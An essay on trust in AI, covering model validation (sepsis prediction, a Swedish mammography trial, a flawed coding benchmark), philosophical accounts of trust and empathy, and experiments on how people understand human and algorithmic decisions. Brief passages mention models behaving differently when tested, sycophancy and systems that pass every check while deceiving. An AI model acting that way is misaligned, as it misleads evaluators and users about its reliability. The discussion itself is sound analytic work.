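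He does not ask for a full account of the mechanism. A patient can trust a doctor without studying the biology of the disease, if the patient understands that the doctor's decision was competent and served the patient's interests. Similarly, an AI user needs the reasons for the particular decision. A credit model might predict defaults well by using postcodes as a proxy for race, and an officer who cares about equal treatment would want to know that.

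Shen would reply that the contract can include equal treatment and the model can be tested for it. The lender could compare the model's errors for different groups, or alter only the postcode on an application and see whether the score changes. The investor could check the holdings for coal companies without asking about the broker's motives. This works for interests someone has thought to specify, but an explanation can also reveal a conflict nobody anticipated. Shen himself lists dealing with vaguely specified contracts as a benefit of interpretability.

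Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. A doctor who studies an explanation to decide whether an output is wrong is monitoring the AI, so the explanation does not increase the doctor's trust. Ferrario and Loi do not claim that trust requires transparency, and tests can establish the AI's reliability without any explanation.

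Patients are in a different position, because they depend on the doctor and the AI together. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a possible skin cancer. A heat map shows that the AI relied mainly on parts of the picture far from the lesion, so the dermatologist overrules it. If explanations help doctors catch errors in this way, they make the pair more reliable and give patients a better reason to trust it, as long as the doctor doesn't trust the AI completely.

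The first half of this analysis depends on the definition of trust. If trust is a willingness to depend on a system, a doctor can trust an AI and still check some of its outputs, as a pilot trusts an aircraft and still reads the instruments. The second half depends on whether explanations help doctors catch errors. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

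### How testers validate a model

Validation usually begins by testing the model on held-out data, which the developer keeps out of training. This data usually comes from the same hospital or lender as the training data, and often from the same years, so a good result shows only that the model works in that setting.

In external validation, another institution tests the model on its own cases. Shen describes how developers trained early medical models on one hospital's data and wrongly concluded that they would work at another. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) attributes such variation to differences in hospitals' patients, practices and data quality.

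Neither test shows whether using the model helps anyone. It may correctly predict what doctors already know, or raise so many alarms that doctors stop responding. A randomised trial tests this by assigning patients at random to care with or without the model, then comparing the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the model.

The hospital also has to monitor the model after adopting it, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. A lender has the same problem if it tested its model when unemployment was low and a recession follows.

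Each test covers only the task the testers chose. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and some defenders of black boxes propose similar limits for models. Under such limits, the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk could have been approved for predicting deaths under normal care, but not for deciding who should go home.

### Three hundred cases without a failure

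Suppose a model handles 300 cases without a failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

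When a model passes 300 test cases without a failure, statisticians can use the rule of three to put an upper bound on its failure rate of 3/300, or about 1 per cent. If the model failed more often than that, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 cases without a failure.

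The bound holds only if the cases are independent. If the 300 cases are ten scans from each of 30 patients, and the model tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent cases would, and the bound rises to nearly 10 per cent.

The bound also holds only for cases like those in the test. Suppose 2 per cent of a lender's applicants have just returned from a career break, so a test of 300 typical applications includes six of them. The overall bound is 1 per cent, but six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent for this group (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). If the test included none of them, it sets no limit on their failure rate.

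Testers must also report every attempt. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, each of which fails in 1 per cent of cases. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one version gets through 300 cases without a failure is about 63 per cent. A buyer who hears only about that version will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

### A sepsis model outside the developer's tests

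Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so many hospitals use software to look for patients at risk. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record systems, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays.

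Other hospitals found similar problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The loss was smaller for Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, for which the meta-analysis found an average AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.73 that Epic had reported.

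In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted the model before using it. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score for each one at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

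| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for it, and only Michigan's figure fell below that range, by 0.01. The original model's failure is therefore outdated as evidence about the current one. However, Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original, and 95 had moved to the new one.

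The AUC does not show some differences that matter on a ward. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37 instead of using 14, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. Even at 14, about seven of every eight patients flagged in Michigan did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to run their own validation and find ways to cope with false alarms.

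The researchers also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour when there is no blood count. This removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, and the AUC of 0.82 does not cover them.

The result also depends on how the researchers count. The figures in the table count each visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Staff would have had to assess between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case. The study measured predictions, so it does not show whether the model saves lives.

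### A randomised trial in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden compared mammogram screening with and without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. The researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which a program first scored each mammogram for its risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the others.

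The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. They include cancers that the screening missed. The Lancet published these results in January 2026. The table also includes earlier results from the trial.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
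| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Screening with AI found more cancers, with almost the same rate of false positives, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This result met the trial's aim of showing that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, but it did not establish that AI reduces them.

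This is good evidence for the third premise, because the researchers tested a black box much as they would test a drug, and they tested it together with the radiologists who made the decisions. Ferrario and Loi doubt that anyone can yet use large amounts of test data to assess a particular doctor working with an AI. MASAI showed how a large screening service performed with the program, though it did not assess individual radiologists.

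The results apply to one program and one type of mammography machine, used by mostly experienced Swedish radiologists. A clinic with different equipment or less experienced staff would need its own evidence. The trial did not measure deaths, and some of the additional cancers detected might never have caused harm.

### A benchmark for language models

Developers of language models rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a way to mark the answers. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real programming problems, each with automatic tests that a correct solution should pass. OpenAI released it in 2024 after software developers checked the problems.

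In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Even if the other 362 problems were sound, about 16 per cent of the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so those problems were no longer held-out data. It said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

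Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is and problems it has already seen make it look better, so a user who knows only the final score cannot tell which effect is larger. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in use.

A general-purpose language model is also harder to validate than a mammography program because its users ask for so many things that no test can sample them all in proportion to how often they come up. The MASAI trial tested a program with a defined task on the women it was meant for. A language model's high score on programming problems is weak evidence about the quality of its medical advice.

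### Trust in the testers

Most people who accept a vaccine have never read a vaccine trial. They rely on a doctor or regulator who tells them the vaccine is safe, or on family members who have had it. Testing therefore makes them right to rely on the vaccine only if the reports that reach them are honest and competent, a condition the second premise leaves out. The same condition applies to a patient whose hospital says its AI has passed a trial.

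Von Eschenbach similarly argues that when experts vouch for a black box, people can follow their advice while remaining sceptical of the technology, so their trust is in the experts. He recommends asking whether people can trust the whole system around an AI, including its designers, the doctors who use it and the auditors who inspect it. He disagrees with the defenders of validation less than it first appears, because both sides leave most patients depending on other people's judgement of the model.

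Validation thus moves trust from the model to the testers, and patients need some reason to trust the testers, such as their independence from the developer. Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. When Wong and colleagues tested it, they knew of no earlier outside test at several sites, and they learned Epic's own figures in an online meeting with two people from the company. The new model's results largely matched Epic's figures, but the original model's had not, and a hospital could not have known which to expect without an outside test.

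Independent testers can still ask the wrong question or overlook a faulty test, so they also need to publish enough for others to find their mistakes. Wong and colleagues reported how many sepsis cases they had left out, so a doctor at Michigan can see that the AUC excludes nearly a third of them. Readers can't make this kind of check when a developer reports only the best of 20 versions.

A source's record also gives people reason to trust or doubt it. Someone who checks a few scientific claims and finds them accurate has a reason to believe others from the same source. After repeated false promises from politicians or companies, a person has a reason to doubt the next official assurance, even if it is true. They may reject a well-tested model without making any mistake about the model itself, and another accuracy figure from the same institution is unlikely to persuade them.

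Inspectors could check the testers, but at some point a patient has to take somebody's word. The patient can at least ask what that person stands to gain, and whether they would lose their licence or reputation if they lied. People learn to judge one another's motives this way long before they have to decide whether to trust a machine.

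## The argument that people trust by imagining themselves in another's place

A loan officer who lends to an old friend can imagine owing the money and having to face the friend after a missed payment. The officer cannot imagine being a credit model. Some writers think this leaves trust in machines without its normal basis. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. To trust an agent beyond its track record, a person needs some idea of what moves it.
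2. With other people, we get this idea by imagining ourselves in their place.
3. This works because human minds are alike.
4. Machines are not like us in this way.
5. Trust in a machine therefore lacks its usual ground.

Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* gives a popular version of this argument. It calls AI systems alien minds and says that people can largely predict one another because they share the human experience.

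The first premise concerns trust beyond a track record because a record covers only situations like those that produced it. A bookkeeper who has handled small sums honestly for ten years may have a conscience, or may never have had the chance to steal much, so an employer cannot tell from the record alone whether to trust them with the company's savings. The conclusion is fairly modest because it allows for trust on other grounds, such as validation results.

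### Trust and reliance

The first premise draws on a distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

Baier holds that trusting people means depending on their good will. Someone who trusts others accepts that they could do harm but does not expect them to. Suppose someone has poisoned food in a local shop. Customers may keep buying there because they think the new security guards will frighten poisoners away, but then they are relying on the poisoners' fear and no longer trusting their fellow shoppers.

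Good will matters because the trusted person usually has some discretion. Parents cannot tell a babysitter what to do in every situation, so they depend on her to care about the child and understand the job. But good will is not enough by itself. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if she means well, she has taken on more than the parents entrusted to her.

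The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* covers two later accounts. Karen Jones (1996) also ties trust to good will, and treats it as a kind of optimism about the other person. Katherine Hawley (2014) thinks that motives do not distinguish trust from reliance. In her account, trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Someone who regularly eats a colleague's leftovers relies on the colleague to bring too much lunch, but has no reason to feel betrayed on a day without leftovers. There would be a reason if the two regularly ate together and the colleague had talked about what to bring the next day.

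Hawley's account supports the distinction but not the first premise as stated, because a customer can rely on a plumber to keep a commitment without any view of why he keeps it. The premise is more plausible as a claim about evidence. In *Trust and Empathy*, Spaulding says she would rely on a new plumber from a reputable company, but would get a second opinion if he proposed a very expensive repair for what looked like a small problem. To take his word for it, she would need to believe that something like loyalty or respect for his customers motivates him.

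Philosophers can use any of these accounts to deny that people can trust machines. Hawley points out that it makes no sense to feel betrayed by a shelf that collapses under a vase. Jones writes that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and that people can merely rely on machinery. Koskinen, in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, holds that the trust scientists place in each other is possible only between agents who can take responsibility for what they do, and that AI applications cannot.

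One reply is that "trust" has more than one meaning. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that things will turn out as expected, from affective trust, which includes the expectation that the other party ought to be dependable and will be for that reason. Only affective trust can end in betrayal. Anyone willing to depend on a machine at some risk can have predictive trust in it, as a loan officer can in a credit model. Jones's wording also leaves room for artificial agents. *Justified Trust As a Function of Competence and Alignment* (2024), which is on the same side of the debate, ties justified trust to what a system can do and how well its aims fit what people want.

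Settling the meaning of the word would not help the officer much. The useful part of the first premise is that a good record may not carry over to a new situation. The pneumonia model's rule about asthma showed that this also applies to machines, where the closest equivalent to a motive is what the model has learned to track.

### Imagination or a theory of minds

The second premise comes from simulation theory, an account of how people understand each other that the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s. In Goldman's version, a person predicts what someone else will feel or do in three steps:

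1. Imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires.
2. Let one's own feelings and decision-making respond to them, without acting on the result.
3. Attribute the result to the other person.

Goldman used a story by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. Two men share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after both their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When asked, 96 per cent of people said the second man would be more upset. Goldman thought they had probably imagined each man's situation and noticed which felt worse, since it was unlikely that they all knew a psychological law about missed flights.

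Gordon's and Heal's accounts require less than this. Gordon held that people look at the world from the other person's position and consider what to do, and that they need not first examine their own feelings and then transfer them. Heal limited the claim to thoughts that follow from one another for reasons. A person can predict what a colleague will conclude from a set of facts by thinking about those facts, but cannot work out in the same way how a drug or a sleepless night will affect the colleague.

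The main rival, often called the theory theory, holds that people learn general rules about minds, such as that people who want something usually do what they believe will get it, and apply these rules much as they apply what they know about the weather. One source of evidence is how children develop. Most three-year-olds expect a person to look for a toy where it is now, even if someone moved it while that person was out of the room. By the age of five, most children expect the person to look where the toy was before. Theory theorists say the children have acquired a better theory of belief, while simulation theorists say they have become better at setting aside their own knowledge.

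Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols (1992) raised a harder problem for simulation. If people predict others' behaviour by using their own minds as a model, they should predict even irrational behaviour correctly, because their own minds have the same quirks. But other people's behaviour often surprises them. In a study by Ellen Langer (1975), office workers who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had simply received one wanted $1.96. Few people who read about the study expect such a gap. Simulation theorists reply that these readers imagine the situation inaccurately, because reading about choosing a ticket is not much like choosing one. Goldman, Nichols and Stich all later accepted that people use both simulation and theories about how minds work.

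If people understand each other partly through learned rules, they can learn rules about machines too. An officer who has noticed that a credit model does badly with self-employed applicants has part of a theory of that model without having imagined being it. The second premise is therefore safest when limited to the claim that imagination is one important source of evidence about motives.

### Two roles for empathy

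Kidder argues in *Can the Relationship Between Empathy and Trust Explain Our Distrust in AI?* that imagination plays two roles in trust. He uses "empathy" to mean a process that requires imaginatively simulating another person's perspective.

Empathy's first role is to provide evidence. Kidder describes a lender who is asked for a loan by two people. She tries to imagine the first person's attitude towards her but can't. She can imagine the second feeling respect and good will towards her, so, other things being equal, she is more likely to trust the second.

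Empathy's second role is as evidence for trusting the person who shows it. For example, someone asks a friend for advice about a career decision, and the friend replies with platitudes or with what he would want for himself. The friend may be intelligent and well-meaning, but he has given no sign of understanding what the decision is like for the person making it.

Kidder thinks these roles explain two kinds of distrust in AI. People distrust algorithms because they seem opaque, which he attributes to people being unable to imagine an algorithm's perspective. They also distrust algorithms for being rigid, since an algorithm cannot imagine a person's perspective. On the second point he cites an experiment by Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022), in which participants preferred moral judgements that humans made with discretion to those of an algorithm that strictly applied transparent fairness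 principles written by people.

Kidder offers the account as an explanation of algorithm aversion, but the first role does not fit the experiments well. It is just as hard to imagine being an algorithm before it makes a mistake as afterwards, yet people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments became averse to the model only after they had watched it err. The second role fits better, because Qin and colleagues found that people prefer humans when they see a need for personal treatment, which is where Kidder would expect an algorithm's lack of empathy to matter.

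### Machines that judge people

A credit model also scores applicants, who have reasons to care how it does so. D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney (2022), in *The Empathy Gap*, argue that AI can forecast behaviour but cannot assess whether a person is trustworthy. Their main example is a letter to a newspaper's advice column from a woman called GH. In 2016, while in an abusive relationship and with no money of her own, she missed three payments on a student overdraft. Her bank registered a default, which she learned of only after leaving her partner. She immediately began to repay £60 a month, but years later her low credit score still prevented her from buying a home.

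The score reflected GH's missed payments, but the columnist, Anna Tims, saw that GH had an excuse for them. D'Cruz and colleagues contrast this excuse with an imaginary finding that residents of Tottenham repay less often when the local football team is losing. Both facts might help to predict repayment, but the team's losses would not excuse a missed payment. D'Cruz and colleagues conclude that facts that make a forecast more accurate need not bear on a person's character.

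Two more of their examples show why a track record needs interpretation. A friend promises to collect someone from the airport but does not turn up, because he has rushed his partner to hospital with a severe allergic reaction. He is no less trustworthy for that. Another friend keeps the same promise, but only because a radio programme about airports reminded him, so it would still be unwise to count on him next time.

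A lender might answer that it isn't interested in GH's character, only in whether it will get its money back. D'Cruz and colleagues reply that people still experience a refusal as a verdict on their character, and that distrust can bring about the behaviour it predicts. They cite an experiment by Slepian and Ames in which people's expectations of whether others would trust them helped explain how honestly they behaved in a game.

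They concede that empathy may make decisions less accurate. In a study they cite, a rule using only a defendant's age and number of missed court dates predicted better than almost all human judges who would fail to appear in court. They still want a person with empathy to take part in decisions about whether someone deserves trust, because that person can recognise an excuse. The lender would have to weigh fairness to people like GH against the extra defaults when officers accept bad excuses.

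Language models have changed part of this debate since 2022. D'Cruz and colleagues wrote that no existing system could do what Tims did, but a current language model, given GH's letter, can write that abuse excuses the missed payments. D'Cruz and colleagues could reply that this is only the appearance of empathy, and they warn that a system displaying empathy it does not have invites too much trust. But GH mainly needs the lender to disregard the default. A written rule that lenders must ignore defaults from a period of documented abuse would do that without empathy in the individual decision. D'Cruz and colleagues accept that such a rule is possible, but point out that someone with moral judgement must first see the need for it. That is a good reason to have people write the rules, but a weaker reason to have a person review every score, except for hardships the rules do not yet cover.

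### Mistaken reasons and failed imagination

People often do not know what influenced them, let alone what influences others. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

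In other experiments, Nisbett and Wilson compared participants' explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of people who had only read a description of the situation. The explanations and guesses were very similar, even where both were wrong. Participants seem to have explained themselves with the same common-sense ideas that anyone else would have used. This counts against the second premise because people's accounts of their own motives may be guesses, and someone who imagines being in their place may make the same wrong guess and take the agreement as confirmation.

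These findings only partly weaken the argument, because the researchers chose influences that nobody would regard as a reason. A shopper who is wrong about why she picked one pair of stockings can still be right that she was shopping for her sister. Heal never claimed that her version of simulation covers effects such as an item's position. But the motives that matter most for trust may be ones that people prefer not to see in themselves. A financial adviser, for example, may sincerely believe that the fund paying him the highest commission is best for his client.

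Spaulding describes a dispute over whether people can imagine being someone else. Peter Goldie argued that they can at best imagine themselves in the other person's situation. Katherine Tullmann replied that even this fails, because their own beliefs, goals and values colour whatever they imagine. For example, a loan officer who has always had savings may imagine missing a payment and conclude that only a careless person would do it.

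The officer may then mistake a failure of imagination for a fact about the applicant. Cardiff University's *How Empathy Inhibits Trust* (2017) observes that people who manage to see another person's point of view tend to think that person is right, while those who try and fail tend to think the view has no merit. A phrase like "I will never understand why he would want that" usually expresses disapproval.

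Tullmann and Olivia Bailey recommend that people with very different experiences stop trying to imagine each other's outlook and instead listen and trust what they hear. Spaulding objects that humility is no basis for trust. Parents who did not understand someone's competence and motives would not leave their children with that person merely because they felt it was not their place to judge. Her objection supports the first premise, but it doesn't show that imagination can provide this understanding when two people's lives have little in common.

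### Con artists and biased empathy

A con artist can exploit both of Kidder's roles, as he recognises. The con artist imagines what the victim hopes for, and then gives a convincing display of sympathy. How much such a display should count depends on how often untrustworthy people manage it:

- Odds after the sign = odds before × (chance that a trustworthy agent shows the sign ÷ chance that an untrustworthy agent shows it)

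Suppose, with invented numbers, that four out of five strangers are trustworthy, so the odds that a given stranger is are 4 to 1. Nine in ten trustworthy people seem sincere in conversation, as do three in ten untrustworthy people. Seeming sincere then multiplies the odds by three, to 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92 per cent. If the only untrustworthy people were practised con artists, nine in ten of whom also seem sincere, seeming sincere would leave the odds at 4 to 1.

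Empathy is also biased. D'Cruz and colleagues cite evidence that people empathise more easily with members of their own group. They also quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares empathy to a spotlight and complains that it is insensitive to numbers. They answer that assessing one person calls for a spotlight. But a loan officer assesses forty people a day. If the officer empathises more easily with applicants who resemble the officer, those applicants' excuses will get a hearing that others' do not, even though each decision may look compassionate by itself.

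These problems show that imagining oneself in another's place provides unreliable evidence. It may still be the usual ground of trust between people, but the problems weaken any suggestion that trust in machines is worse for lacking it.

### Strangers with something to lose

People depend on many others whose minds they never consider. Schneier (2023), in *AI and Trust*, lists the people he had trusted by 10:30 one morning, including a taxi driver, thousands of other drivers, the maintenance engineers and pilot of his plane, and everyone who had handled his breakfast. He could not have imagined himself in the place of each of them. Baier mentions travellers who fall asleep on trains among strangers, and British burglars and police who used to trust each other not to carry deadly weapons.

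Perhaps such people are dependable because they have something to lose, a hypothesis that *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* develops. According to the essay, trust between people rests on a mechanism spread across the group. People who break a norm feel guilt and fear exclusion, others remember what they did, and some will punish them even at their own expense. The essay cites an experiment by Fehr and Gächter (2002) in which participants paid to punish those who had not cooperated, although they gained nothing from it. Cooperation collapsed unless punishment was possible.

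A defender of the empathic argument can reply that people know a stranger fears disgrace because they would fear it themselves, but they could also know this from a general rule. A shopkeeper can expect the threat of a fine to deter thieves without imagining being one. Baier would add that depending on someone's fear of punishment is reliance, not trust. If so, much of what people casually call trust in strangers is reliance, which is enough for them to eat breakfast and board planes.

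On this view, a machine still lacks the stake in the outcome that people have. A program may lose reward during training, but the essay distinguishes this from a loss that someone feels. The program cannot lose friends or a livelihood. The company that sells it can lose customers and lawsuits, so a user may have much the same grounds for relying on the company as on an airline.

### How alike minds have to be

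The third and fourth premises depend on what kind of likeness imagination needs. *Reasons not to trust AI* argues that evolution has made people sensitive to subtle signs of honesty that are hard for other people to fake, such as the nervousness most people feel when lying. There is no reason to expect the same signs from a machine. People also infer a lot about each other from little evidence. Someone who passes the bar exam very probably has many other abilities that a lawyer needs, because in humans those abilities go together. An employer can infer less about an AI system that passes the same exam.

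The same essay's best evidence that machines are different is adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to make a model fail. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier completely mislabel a picture, even when the classifier otherwise seems to have mastered the category. People generally cannot predict which inputs will cause such errors.

Language models complicate the fourth premise, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter of condolence can predict roughly what it will write by imagining what a considerate person would say. This works because the model has learned from letters by such people, whether or not it has anything like their feelings.

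That success may be limited. People can also predict a pocket calculator by imagining themselves in its place, since anyone who does the sum will know what the display will show. The person and the calculator need nothing in common except that both get the right answer. Trust between people also depends on knowing when the other person will go wrong. An officer can imagine how a tired colleague might misread a date or be too lenient with a charming applicant. It is much harder to imagine why a model that explains a contract clearly would invent one of its clauses. So imagination may help users predict a language model's correct answers better than its errors, which they have more need to predict.

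Training on human text also weakens the signs of trustworthiness that people look for. Developers adjust language models according to human judgements of their answers, which rewards seeming helpful and sincere. *Reasons not to trust AI* cites sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as proof that this appearance can mislead. An untrustworthy model may seem sincere about as often as a trustworthy one, and by the odds above, seeming sincere would then be no evidence of trustworthiness. People may still imagine themselves in the machine's place. Yang, Folke and Shafto argue in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people project their own beliefs onto an AI when they interpret its explanations.

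### Questioning instead of imagining

Chater and Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, suggest that people build trust by questioning each other instead. People can't inspect one another's brains and are poor at observing their own thinking, so they ask for reasons, raise objections and notice whether the answers fit together over time. Chater and Myers propose that people treat AI the same way, which they call interactive explainability. A user can ask the system to justify an answer, ask what it would say if an assumption changed, compare its answers to related questions, or point out that it said something different yesterday.

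This proposal is compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's findings. Chater and Myers agree that people invent plausible reasons after the fact, and say that human conversation works because people test those reasons instead of believing them. A manager does not need to know whether an employee's account of a decision is an accurate memory. If the employee gives the same account next week and acts on it in the next case, the manager can plan around it.

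Chater and Myers acknowledge that people also trust each other because they share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body. A person's stated reason probably reflects something about the thinking behind it, but that inference is far less secure for a language model. They also concede that a capable enough system, human or artificial, could pass every check and still be unreliable in ways that matter, and that it might be trying to deceive. Cross-examination therefore has the same weakness as a sincere manner, because it helps only if untrustworthy systems fail it more often than trustworthy ones. For that reason, they still see a need for research into models' internal workings, particularly for safety.

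Studying explanations given as dialogue is one way to test whether conversation helps. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) describes earlier findings on interactive explanations as mixed, with some evidence that such explanations improve people's objective understanding. But people who understand a system better may still trust it in the wrong cases, and a system that answers every objection fluently might make users less careful.

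Some systems are also easier to question than others. A credit model that produces only a number cannot give reasons for it, but an officer can see how the model behaves by testing it on altered applications. A chatbot can answer a "what if" question, but its answer may differ from what it would actually do. The officer could check by giving the chatbot an altered application in a new conversation.

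### Whether machines face a stricter standard

If people are opaque too, it may be unfair to demand that machines be transparent. *Why Humans Can't Trust Humans* (2023) makes this point by parodying the Scientific American essay, with "human" in place of "AI". In the parody, a driver might decide to hit a child who has run into the road, so there is now a "human alignment problem". Galois' *Should It Be Easier to Trust Machines or Harder to Trust Humans?* notes that people remain more uneasy about black-box methods in potentially dangerous uses such as driving, although these methods have matched or exceeded human accuracy on tasks like identifying skin lesions.

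The parody works where the original relies on opacity alone, because nobody can look inside a driver's head either. It works less well on the original's claim that training data fixes an AI's picture of the world. That claim is false of people, who keep learning from those around them, so substituting one word doesn't show that people and AIs are alike in every way that matters.

Philosophers have had the same dispute. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people let human officials explain their decisions by their beliefs and aims, without an account of their brains, and should not generally expect more of an algorithm. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, reply that algorithms should meet a higher standard in some situations.

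*Reasons not to trust AI* questions why anyone would start by holding AI and people to equal standards. An AI system is a product made by developers with interests of their own, and the standards for other technologies may suit it better than those for people. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not settle how much transparency to require, because regulators approve some drugs, which are also products, even though nobody knows how they work.

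Scale is a stronger reason to hold models to a stricter standard. An officer who wrongly distrusts applicants with career breaks affects only the forty files on one desk each day, and a colleague may judge the next such applicant differently. A model with the same fault rejects these applicants at every branch. A lender can also test a model more thoroughly than it can test an officer. It can give the model the same application a thousand times, changing one fact each time, whereas an officer would soon recognise the file.

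But a lender should test its officers as well as the model. It can send them pairs of invented applications that differ in a single fact, as researchers have long done with employers to detect discrimination in hiring. If the officers penalise career breaks more heavily than the model does, replacing the model with their judgement would be worse for applicants who have taken one, however easily the officers can explain their decisions.

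## Evidence that people read machines as if they were people

Loan officers can usually give reasons for their decisions, and colleagues who hear those reasons may feel that they know how the officers think. Experiments suggest that people feel they understand human decision-makers even when they have little basis for it, and that they feel this less about algorithms. But other experiments suggest that people expect a machine to answer much as they would themselves. Both findings are relevant to the empathic argument, although only some of the experiments measured trust.

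### The feeling of understanding a person

Psychologists have found that after people try to explain in detail how something works, such as a mechanical device or a public policy, they usually rate their understanding of it lower than they did before. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments, with 2,699 people in total, that tested for the illusion of understanding in medicine. In the first, participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer, explained the process, and then rated their understanding again. They had overestimated their understanding of the doctor more than their understanding of the algorithm.

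Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found the same pattern in three experiments with about 400 people each. Participants read about a person or an algorithm that judged whether a prisoner would reoffend, screened job applicants from recorded interviews, or diagnosed a disease from scans. Half rated how well they understood the process straight away, from 1 to 7. The other half first explained the process, writing "GAP" for any step they did not know.

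| Decision-maker | Understanding, rated straight away | Understanding, rated after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm predicting reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm screening applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People who rated their understanding straight away felt they understood the humans much better than the algorithms. Among those who had first tried to explain, most of this gap disappeared, although ratings for the recruiter were still 0.8 points higher. Ratings for the algorithms started lower, so they had less room to fall, which may account for some of the narrowing.

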